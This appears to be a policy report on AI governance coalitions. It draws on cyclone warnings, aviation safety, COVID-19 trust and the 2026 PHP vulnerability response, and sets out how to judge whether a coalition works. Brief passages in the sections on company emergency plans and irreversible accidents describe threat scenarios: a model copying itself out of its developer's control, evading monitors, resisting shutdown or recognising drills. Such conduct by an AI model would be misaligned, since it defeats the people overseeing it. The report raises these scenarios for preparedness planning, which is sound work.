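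Middle powers need not make every AI rule wait for the United States and China. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Some of them, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty is still not in force. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and took effect 15 months after it opened for signature. Middle powers could copy that rule for measures that do some good without the great powers, such as common tests for AI models on their markets and shared incident reports.

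Countries could also agree by treaty not to host untested frontier training. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the best openly available models only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so more countries may soon be able to build dangerous systems or attract companies that want to escape stricter rules elsewhere. If France, India, the Gulf states and others signed such a treaty, those companies would have fewer places to go. Much like the trade rules in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would also answer the objection in Washington that strict rules would only drive companies abroad. The best time for a country to sign would be before it has a company doing such training, when it would give up little, although the Baltic states show that a country may abandon a promise once keeping it becomes harder.

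## Preparing for and responding to emergencies together

Laws and treaties take years to agree, and a serious AI accident or attack may come first. How much harm it does would then depend on the partnerships already operating. The best evidence on how such partnerships perform comes from cyclones, air crashes and COVID-19. In October 2026, an emergency also tested one such partnership, after AI helped uncover two flaws in the software behind most websites.

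### Cyclone warnings in Bangladesh

In November 1970 the Bhola cyclone sent a storm surge over the coast of what is now Bangladesh and killed about 300,000 people. Within three years the new country's government and its Red Crescent Society had founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. Its 76,000 volunteers belong to 3,801 village units, each with ten women and ten men, according to *Building Resilience from the Grassroots*. When a cyclone approaches, they warn their own villages with megaphones and hand-held sirens. If the government advises people to leave, they help those who would struggle to reach a shelter, such as disabled people, pregnant women and children.

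The death tolls below come mainly from PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*. The figure for 2020 and the lower one for 2007 come from *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | About 300,000 | No volunteer programme and few shelters |
| Gorky, 1991 | About 139,000 | A stronger storm; volunteers at work, but still few shelters |
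| Sidr, 2007 | 3,500 to 4,234 | Many more shelters; mangrove forest absorbed some of the surge |
| Amphan, 2020 | About 20 | More than two million people moved to shelters; the storm had weakened and came ashore in India |

The volunteers alone can't explain the fall in deaths, because the programme was already 18 years old when Gorky struck. The storm killed more than 20,000 of the 110,000 people on the island of Kutubdia, according to *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. Bern and colleagues (1993) surveyed survivors in the worst-hit areas. About 22 per cent of the people who had not reached a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who had reached one survived. Warnings were little use to people with nowhere safe to go. The government had built 132 shelters after the cyclones of 1960 and 1961, according to *Non-evacuation to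 cyclone shelters*, and the country had a few thousand by 2007. Forecasts also improved. Since the 1980s the meteorological department has issued bulletins on each storm's path and strength, and since 2009 people have been able to hear warnings by phone.

Chance matters too. In May 1994 a cyclone of similar strength took nearly the same path as Gorky and killed about 350 people. Shelters and warnings can hardly have improved enough in three years to explain such a difference, so the tide, the exact place of landfall and people's fresh memories of 1991 probably mattered a lot. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* shows that disaster deaths have also fallen worldwide over the past century, although the population has quadrupled. PreventionWeb attributes part of the fall in Bangladesh to better schooling, better health and lower poverty.

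Nobody has measured how much of the fall in deaths was due to the volunteers. *Relationality*, which praises the programme, calls it a key reason only "at least anecdotally". There may be no fixed share, because volunteers and shelters depend on each other. If a district has shelter places for 10 per cent of its people, volunteers who persuade 60 per cent to leave, instead of 30, save nobody extra. If it has places for everyone, the same volunteers double the number of people who are safe. The best investment is therefore in whichever is scarcer, which in 1991 was shelters.

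### Shared data on air safety

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a confidential reporting system for near misses. NASA runs it, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

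In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 80 per cent in ten years. Its method has five steps:

1. Members choose a type of accident that kills many people, such as pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground.
2. A joint team of pilots, engineers, controllers and officials goes through past accidents event by event and lists what might have broken each chain.
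3. The team scores each remedy on how much it would have helped, how sure they are of that and how well it would apply to future flights.
4. Other specialists estimate cost and feasibility. CAST then adopts a set of measures and assigns each one to particular organisations.
5. Analysts track whether the measures are working and search flight data and pilots' reports for new dangers.

The FAA reports that the fatality risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and it credits CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. One of the most valuable measures was a device that warns pilots of high ground ahead. A manufacturer had developed it before CAST existed, and the FAA later made it compulsory for airliners.

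The starting point also makes the result look better than it is. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people and helped to prompt CAST's creation, and the period after unusually bad years will tend to look better whatever anyone does. Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found in 2024 that the global risk of death per boarding had roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If US risk had followed that trend, it would have fallen by about half, but it fell by 83%. The difference is a rough estimate of what American efforts added, and CAST was only one of them. But even a small part of that difference would be well worth the meetings and data analysis.

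Sharing data does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA had records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there in just over three years, but had not moved the helicopter route.

### Trust and COVID-19

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (The Lancet, 2022), Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared infection rates in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as age and income. Scores for pandemic preparedness, which rate a country's laboratories, plans and health services, had no meaningful association with infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had significantly fewer infections.

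The researchers estimated how many fewer infections the world would have had if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. If the association is causal, there would have been 12.9 per cent fewer infections with Danish levels of trust in government (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 17.8) and 40.3 per cent fewer with Danish levels of trust between people (24.3 to 51.4).

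It is uncertain whether trust itself reduced infections. Trusting countries differ from others in many ways that are hard to measure, such as how people live and work, and people in a dictatorship may not tell pollsters what they think of the government. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Still, a causal link is plausible because people are more willing to stay at home if they expect their neighbours to do the same. The difference in American death rates by party after vaccines arrived also fits this explanation. Preparedness scores may also have failed because they count what a government owns and not whether people will follow its advice.

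### What the working arrangements share

In Bangladesh and in American aviation, people know their duties before anything goes wrong. A volunteer knows which village to warn, and an organisation is responsible for each CAST measure. Everyone also works from the same information about the danger, which is a government forecast in Bangladesh and pooled flight data in aviation. They practise in cyclone drills and flight simulators. In aviation, people who report their own mistakes have some protection from punishment, and the nuclear operators' institute likewise keeps its reports confidential to encourage candour. These cases went fairly well, though, and some failed partnerships probably had the same features, so the features look necessary rather than sufficient.

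AI has only parts of this. California and New York require large developers to report serious incidents, but those laws do not offer leniency to a company that volunteers a near miss. An equivalent of NASA's system would need a body that can receive reports but cannot punish anyone. Anonymity would be harder to protect than it is among thousands of pilots, because readers could often guess which of the handful of frontier companies had the accident. The body might therefore have to publish only general lessons and share the details only with the companies and a regulator. It would also need a rule like the FAA's exception for crimes, so that a company could not escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it.

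### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The non-profit PHP Foundation pays some of the developers who maintain it. In 2024 one developer noticed a fault in how PHP handles memory. Nobody had found a practical way to attack it, and each possible repair had a drawback: one would have broken older software, another would have made servers easier to overload, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The small security team made decisions by consensus, and work on the repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

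In 2026 the foundation joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. As part of the programme, the security firm Calif audited PHP and found that an attacker could use this fault and a related one to take over a server. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws. The partners then kept the flaws secret under an embargo until a fix was ready.

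| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif | Reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers |
| August to October | PHP's developers and their partners | Wrote the fix and prepared its release in secret |
| 17 October | Unknown attackers | Made the first recorded attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | Unknown | The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score |
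| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif | Published a video of a working attack by mistake |
| 21 October | Chainguard, a software distributor | Released the fix more than six hours early |
| 21 October | PHP Foundation | Released the fix to everyone, a day ahead of the original plan |
| 26 October | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Confirmed attacks and gave federal agencies until Thursday to protect themselves |

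Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains why so many organisations had to know about the vulnerabilities. The PHP project publishes only source code, so distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat had to turn the fix into packages that people could install. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the maintainers did not know. Cloudflare and other firewall companies prepared filters to protect sites whose owners were slow to update.

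A shared secret is safe only if every organisation that knows it keeps it. If 40 organisations each had an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so, the secret would hold only 67 per cent of the time. The PHP partners kept theirs for about ten weeks, which is impressive by that standard. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) considers the process in some ways a model, but one that broke down at the critical moment.

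Chainguard deliberately released the fix early, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified protecting customers early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports do not hold up. Lorenc's argument is stronger in hindsight, since InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) confirms that Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the fix. But attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and AI now helps them turn that knowledge into an attack much faster. By acting alone, Chainguard protected its own customers and increased the danger for everyone else. If it believed the reports, it should have pressed for all the distributors to release together.

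The feared wave of attacks did not come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the embargo largely worked but that luck helped, because the flaws were hard to exploit. On 25 October an attacker with suspected links to China took control of 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that investigators withdrew their claim that a separate break-in at a European government agency had used the flaws. Even specialists lacked a reliable picture of the damage within the first week.

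The response worked least well for small site owners. Many operators spent 21 October finding out whether they used PHP at all, and hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution. Greig cites a scan that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them (about 15 per cent) running versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reports that a month after the emergency, researchers had found another flaw that reopened a similar route of attack.

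By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Damage would be low after either a good response or an exaggerated threat. Attackers took over 25 servers, which shows that the threat was real, but nobody can say how many more they would have taken without the ten weeks of preparation.

Money helped make that preparation possible. The PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a new security team in May, funded by a grant from the open-source security project Alpha-Omega. The foundation's full-time developers could also set aside their other work to write the fix. Whittaker nevertheless calls such projects massively underfunded, because large companies use PHP without paying their share. Fixing the consensus rule would cost less. A security team needs someone who can choose between imperfect repairs when members disagree,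 as the complaint about vetoes in broad coalitions would suggest.

### Plans that companies make alone

PHP's maintainers and distributors at least had an established custom of fixing flaws together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that frontier companies have little comparable practice for handling a serious AI accident. Their safety policies set out when a company will restrict its own model, but barely cover how companies, cloud providers and governments should respond together if those restrictions fail. Neglected scenarios include a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but does not become more capable, and a cyberattack that also disables safety procedures in a biology laboratory. In such a crisis, the people in charge might never have discussed their plans with one another.

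Other fields settle parts of their emergency response in advance. US agencies each take responsibility for an industry and bring its companies together, governments must report certain disease outbreaks to WHO within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear accidents. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

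A developer's plan might assume that its cloud provider would shut down a rogue model immediately, while the provider planned to wait for the developer's request. Comparing the two plans would reveal the problem, which neither company would see from its own plan alone. The same exercise could help with the incident channel between the United States and China, because neither government knows what the other would report.

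Companies may resist filing detailed plans, because these limit their managers' freedom and may weaken their position with regulators and rivals. Mengesha thinks openness without a legal duty may be enough to improve coordination substantially. That seems optimistic, given that Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause unilaterally. Mengesha's other suggestions deal better with broken commitments, including a bond that a company would lose if it failed to act as promised. Companies would learn from the registry what others intend to do, but not how close the danger is. That uncertainty could still undermine cooperation. In experiments Mengesha cites, players stopped cooperating to prevent a catastrophe when they did not know how much effort it would take.

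### The comparison with civil defence

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) extends emergency preparation to people and firms that only use AI, drawing on Cold War civil defence and American planning after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He expects what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, which are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for anyone to step in.

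Jackson advises households to keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach, so that they can still pay bills if an agent empties or locks their other account. Firms should limit how fast an agent can act. An agent that mistakenly tries to order a part thousands of times does much less damage if the system accepts only ten orders an hour. Power and water companies should keep manual controls that work without AI. Data centre owners should be able to cut off one misbehaving system without shutting down the whole building, which is difficult today because that system's traffic is hard to tell apart from other customers' traffic.

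Jackson also wants the public to report AI misbehaviour through a version of "See Something, Say Something", the US campaign against terrorism. He accepts that the original campaign produced information of limited accuracy. Flight reports are useful because trained pilots write them and NASA's analysts read them, so an AI hotline would need staff who could tell dangerous failures from harmless chatbot mistakes.

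Firms may hesitate to pay for protection if a careless partner can still infect them. Jackson compares this to a weakest-link problem and suggests that businesses cooperate to fix it, perhaps with government leadership. He appeals mainly to their self-interest, arguing that a firm or country that loses less to accidents may eventually gain more from AI than a rival that adopted it earlier. This argument could bring companies into a partnership even if they care little about safety campaigns, but it works only for harms that cost them money.

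### Measuring how ready a country is

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) suggest how a government might find its weak points using three categories of indicators. They argue that testing a model reveals only part of the risk, because the same model can do more harm in a country with weak hospitals or badly protected networks.

| Category | Examples for cyberattacks | Examples for chemical and biological attacks |
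|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Dependence on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health and density; access to weapons materials |
| Coping capacity: means to respond and recover straight after a shock | Incident tracking; supply of security specialists; how many systems have the latest fixes | Emergency plans; trained medics; stockpiles of medicines |
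| Adaptive capacity: longer-term measures to reduce the risk | Training; security standards; AI tools that predict attacks | Screening of orders for synthetic genetic material; sharing of information about threats |

Some indicators are easy to measure. For instance, the scan of PHP addresses measured how many systems could not receive a standard fix. It is harder to know what a good score is. Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They identified several weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity, but gave no overall score. Without a target or comparable results from other countries, they could not tell whether Australia was ready enough.

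Gandhi and colleagues found the Global Health Security Index useful for biological risks because it publishes its detailed scores. However, Bollyky and colleagues found that preparedness measures including this index had no meaningful association with COVID-19 infections. The index ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before the country had one of the highest death tolls in the world. Gandhi and colleagues regard their indicators as provisional and recommend explaining the evidence for each one. Given the COVID-19 findings, they should add a direct measure of trust, which their summary of indicators lacks. A government could also test its indicators by checking whether regions with better scores restore services faster in drills.

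### Accidents that nobody can reverse

These methods reduce damage, help people recover or teach them how to prevent the next failure. CAST learned from crashes, Bangladesh built shelters after people had drowned, and PHP's maintainers could repair a flaw that reappeared. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they might not get another chance to prepare.

The frameworks largely acknowledge this limit. Jackson focuses on futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which a single accident might cost billions of dollars but would fall far short of destroying a country. The first version of Gandhi and colleagues' framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Mengesha wants more investment in response but still puts prevention first for threats to humanity's survival.

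Preparation can help while a loss of control is still reversible. A report of a model evading its monitors in a test could lead other companies to look for the same behaviour, and a data centre that can isolate one system might stop it from spreading. Both measures depend on people noticing in time and being able to shut the system down despite its resistance. Practising with today's models would show how fast people can respond, but a more capable system might recognise the drill or act faster than they do. The main protection against this risk has to come before anyone trains or releases the system.

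## How to judge whether a coalition is working

Coalitions usually publish how many people signed their statement, how many organisations joined and how often they met, but these numbers don't measure whether anyone is safer. Evaluators therefore separate outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are what the coalition itself produces, such as statements, reports and meetings. Outcomes are changes in what other people do, such as legislators passing a law or a company testing its models more thoroughly. Impact is the resulting reduction in harm.

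### From output to impact

In Bangladesh's cyclone programme, training volunteers is an output, villagers reaching a shelter is an outcome, and fewer deaths are the impact. A coalition can do well at one stage and fail at the next. In 1991, for example, volunteers warned people who had no shelter to go to.

A campaign's effect on AI incidents shrinks at each stage between lobbying and prevention. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. If the bill passes, companies responsible for 60 per cent of serious AI incidents obey it, which prevents a fifth of their incidents. The campaign has then reduced the expected number of serious incidents by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 1.2 per cent. That change would be too small to detect in the yearly figures, although it might be worth far more than the campaign cost.

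Most coalitions report only outputs, partly because they can count them straight away, while a law takes years and has many causes. When the Pro-Human Declaration appeared in March 2026, Hardin could announce its endorsers and a poll in which 83 per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. A separate advertising campaign had a budget of up to $8 million. It was too early for other results. Reporting only outputs becomes a problem when nobody checks later what happened. Of some 1,600 entries that researchers examined on a UN register of sustainable development partnerships, only about 15 per cent had a progress report.

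### The Johannesburg partnerships

The best evidence on how often partnerships fail comes from those that governments, companies and charities registered with the UN around the time of its 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. There were more than 340, on subjects such as clean water, energy and biodiversity. The political scientists Philipp Pattberg, Frank Biermann and colleagues built a database of 340 of them.

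For each partnership, the researchers recorded up to three functions that it claimed to perform, such as training people or transferring technology. They then searched websites, publications and correspondence with the partnerships for matching outputs. They called the result "function-output fit". Global Data Lab's *Climate Cooperative Initiatives Database*, which applies an adapted version to climate projects, gives the formula as the number of functions with relevant outputs divided by the total number of functions. A partnership that promised to train engineers, transfer technology and raise money, but only ran training courses, would score one third. If it published only newsletters, however many, it would score zero.

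Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, report the results after more than five years. About 38 per cent of the partnerships had little or no measurable output, and 42 per cent of the rest did work with no direct relation to their stated goals. In total, 211 partnerships failed in one of these ways. These figures are consistent with a total of about 330 scored partnerships: 125 with little or no output, 86 with unrelated output, and 119 (36 per cent) whose output matched at least some of what they had promised.

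Many partnerships never had the means to do more. Only 30 per cent seemed to have staff, 23 per cent had an office and 15 per cent had a budget plan. Supporters had hoped partnerships would attract new money, but Hale and Mauzerall, in *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally*, found early on that most funding came from governments and less than 1 per cent from the private sector.

These scores measure only output, so even the 36 per cent may include partnerships that changed nothing. A small partnership that did useful work without publishing it could also look inactive. A high failure rate might be acceptable if the few successes were large. Pattberg and Widerberg consider some individual partnerships highly effective, including the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry. But the typical partnership is less effective than these, so someone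 deciding whether to join a new one should start from the low average.

Later partnerships have not clearly done better. *Multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Higham, Bäckstrand and colleagues) reviewed recent research and concluded that newer partnerships repeat many earlier shortcomings. *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits* (Chan, Hale and colleagues, 2022) had data on 276 projects launched at climate summits and found no improvement in output among those from more recent summits, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. A more hopeful study, summarised by the research network Earth System Governance, found that 52 climate projects announced at a UN summit in 2014 were starting to deliver.

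### What the successful partnerships had

In *Explaining variation in the effectiveness of transnational energy partnerships*, Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann (2011) examined why some of the 46 energy partnerships in the database did better than others. They closely studied five of the most effective and five that were operating with modest results, and compared whether good organisation or powerful members mattered most. Institutionalisation, the extent to which a partnership had formal structures and procedures, explained the differences best. Powerful members may have helped further. Success could also be partly a cause of institutionalisation, since a partnership that is already succeeding finds it easier to raise money and hire staff.

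Pattberg and Widerberg list nine conditions for success. A partnership needs the right mix of partners, effective leadership, precise goals, steady funding, professional management and regular monitoring. The last three conditions concern its surroundings: coordination with other bodies in the field, a favourable political setting, and a problem that suits a partnership. They drew the list from published research and did not test it on the 340 partnerships. They also do not say which conditions matter most or how they interact.

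*Make it or break it* (Wanner-Freyland and Miljand, 2026) draws on 49 survey responses and 28 interviews from people in 15 partnerships. Respondents thought nearly every proposed condition was helpful, which gives a funder little guidance. They differed more about obstacles, and three stood out: lack of money, changing government priorities and partners who did little. Short grants kept staff busy writing the next application. Elections removed officials who had taken years to win over, and one partnership lost its champion in a state-owned company after about eight months.

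Wanner-Freyland and Miljand argue that any one of these barriers, such as a hostile government, can stop a partnership, but that removing it does not guarantee success, since the partnership may still have a bad plan. Their evidence is perceptions, mostly from charities, international organisations and partnership staff. Officials, funders and companies answered less often and might have described the same failures differently.

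### Estimating the counterfactual

A coalition may do everything it promised and still make no difference, if the same things would have happened anyway. Researchers have three main ways to estimate what would have happened without the coalition.

Evaluators can compare a coalition's members with non-members. When Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the White House, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and the other ten averaged 40.7. The members would probably have scored higher even without the forum, because they included the leading developers, which had more safety staff and more to publish. The scoring also favoured them slightly, because one of the 30 indicators was belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and companies met it largely through forum membership.

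They can also compare conduct before and after a coalition acts, but they may mistake an existing trend for an effect. Cigarette consumption, for instance, was already falling before the tobacco treaty. Comparing the change among members with the change among outsiders helps account for such trends. Suppose forum members had gone from 60 to 74 points after joining, while other companies went from 35 to 41. Members improved by 14 points, but 6 of those probably reflect changes across the whole industry, which leaves 8 for the forum. This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, and it underestimates the forum's effect if outsiders copied the members. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their data don't allow this comparison.

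The third way is process tracing. The researcher lists what would have to be true if the coalition had caused a decision, then looks for evidence of it in drafts, minutes, letters and votes. Timing can rule out some claims, including the idea that the campaigners' letter of September 2026 prompted the Senate's draft AI bill. Supporting evidence might be a clause copied from the coalition's text, or a private note in which a senator gives the coalition as the reason for a vote. The researcher also has to look equally hard for other causes and distrust interviews with people who want the credit.

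### Which methods work for AI

No method can directly measure success in preventing an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose the chance of one is 1 per cent a year and a coalition cuts it to half a per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 95 per cent with the coalition and 90 per cent without it. Ten such years would therefore be weak evidence that the coalition was working, raising an observer's confidence from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. They would also do little to show that the danger had been imaginary.

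Near misses are more common than disasters, and aviation safety analysts learn a great deal from them. An AI coalition could likewise track how often models escape test environments or attackers get past safeguards. But a campaign for better reporting would raise the count at first, even if systems were getting safer. Recording the share of reports that led to a fix would be more informative.

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because there are few frontier companies, and they tend to join the same schemes. Comparing states would not help much either, because a developer that changes its testing to satisfy California will probably use the same tests for a model it sells in Texas.

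Before-and-after comparisons are more promising when they concern one practice with a clear date, such as letting outside experts test a model before release. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a promise, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. A description of current practice on the day of signing would be even more useful, because without it a company can present old habits as new concessions. Several of the high scores in 2024 did not show that companies had changed their behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models, and some passed the test on labelling AI-made images and sound only because they had no models that made them.

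Process tracing is the most practical way to judge a coalition's effect on laws, because legislatures keep records of drafts, amendments and votes. Company decisions are harder to trace, because internal papers rarely become public without a lawsuit or a whistleblower. A coalition could make later evaluation easier if, before it starts, it wrote down what it expects to happen if it does nothing and gave a copy to someone outside the coalition.

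### A scorecard

Someone who is asked for money or a signature cannot wait years for an evaluation. They can ask five questions about whether a coalition has a realistic chance:

1. Is the demand so specific that two strangers would agree on whether someone had met it?
2. Can at least one member deliver it, either directly or by making refusal costly for whoever can?
3. Is there money for several years?
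4. Is there a way to check compliance?
5. Does a member lose anything by leaving?

The first four features follow from the research on partnerships. The last comes from the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Nobody has tested the five together, so they are more useful for finding gaps than for predicting success. In the table, 0 means the feature is missing, 1 means it is partly there and 2 means it is clearly there. For partnerships that do work themselves, "demand" means the task.

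| Question | Pro-Human Declaration | 2023 White House commitments | International AI Safety Report | Repair of PHP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific demand | 1: Some principles are precise, but many are not | 1: Outside testing is easy to define, "advancing privacy" is not | 2: Publish a full review of the evidence | 2: Fix two known flaws |
| Member able to deliver | 1: Unions and churches can press legislators but cannot pass a law | 2: Companies control how they test their own models | 2: The experts write the report themselves | 2: The maintainers control the code |
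| Money for several years | 2: The Future of Life Institute has large reserves | 2: Most signers are large companies | 1: Britain provides the secretariat, but a later government could stop | 1: A grant pays for a security team, but the project is short of money |
| Way to check | 0: Signers endorse only "the spirit" of the principles | 1: No official monitoring, though researchers could score what companies published | 2: Anyone can see whether a new edition appears | 2: Anyone can read the code and scan for old versions |
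| Cost for leaving | 0: Signers can withdraw freely | 0: No penalty | 0: A country can stop nominating experts without penalty | 0: Chainguard broke the embargo, with no reported penalty beyond criticism |

The declaration scores in the middle for specificity. Its text, reproduced in *Say No To Reckless AI*, rules out systems designed to copy themselves or resist being shut down, a rule that an engineer could turn into a test. It also includes the line "Humanity must remain in control", which almost any company could claim to satisfy.

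Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a single missing feature can make an effort fail. Totals would also favor efforts with modest aims. The International AI Safety Report scores well partly because it doesn't recommend that any government or company change anything. A campaign to prohibit superintelligence would probably score lower, but might still be the better use of money for someone who thinks the danger is great.

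All four efforts score zero on the cost of leaving. This matters little for a scientific report but a lot for promises between competitors. The White House accord of September 2026 would score slightly better than the 2023 commitments on checking, because it has outside auditors, but no better on the cost of leaving. A coalition can make leaving costly even without a government. Members could each deposit a bond that they forfeit if they leave, or hospitals and banks could agree to buy only from developers that stay in.

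### Warning signs

A coalition that scored well at the start can still go wrong, and the easiest sign to spot is that it counts signatures as results. In *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), the campaign group Ekō asks people to help reach one million signatures for the declaration. On a companion page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, it says that delivering the names will give "brave lawmakers a political mandate" to pass laws. That is a plausible first step, but the appeal names no bill. If half the million signers were Americans spread evenly across districts, each member of the House of Representatives would have about 1,150 of them among some 760,000 constituents. A member would find it much harder to ignore a thousand people asking for a vote on a particular bill than the same thousand supporting human control of AI in general.

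Governments, too, can sign up to an initiative and do little about it. Kuramochi, Deneault and Chan examined the climate initiatives that countries joined at the 2021 Glasgow summit and found that most of the national governments that signed did not mention them in their next national climate plans. Some may have acted without writing it down, but checking a signer's plans and budget is a quick test of whether it is acting on its commitment.

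A coalition's demands may also grow vaguer as it recruits, and comparing successive versions of its text will show this. A demand can become narrower without becoming vaguer, as in the September letter to the Senate, which asked for less than the declaration but was more precise. A change from "independent audits" to "robust oversight" would be more worrying, because nobody could then tell whether a company had complied.

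Dependence on one donor is harder to judge from outside, since a large gift may be the only reason the coalition exists. Members can ask how many months the coalition could pay its staff if its largest donor left, and whether it has ever taken a position that donor disliked. Pattberg and Widerberg note that some successful organisations limit how much they take from any one source or charge membership fees. Fees raise less money, but they show which members value the work enough to pay for it.

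The most serious sign that a coalition is not working is a member lobbying against the shared position. In the United States, lobbying reports show which bills a company worked on but not which side it took, so an investigator also has to read its letters to legislators, its comments to agencies and the positions of its trade associations. Political donations can also be evidence, but they need careful interpretation. OpenAI's chief executive asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards in September 2026, while the company's president was a main donor to a super PAC network that favors light regulation. But the donations were not the company's own, and a person can consistently support international standards and oppose state laws. A coalition with a member that lobbies against the shared position should ask it to publicly support a specific bill and to tell its trade associations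 to do the same.
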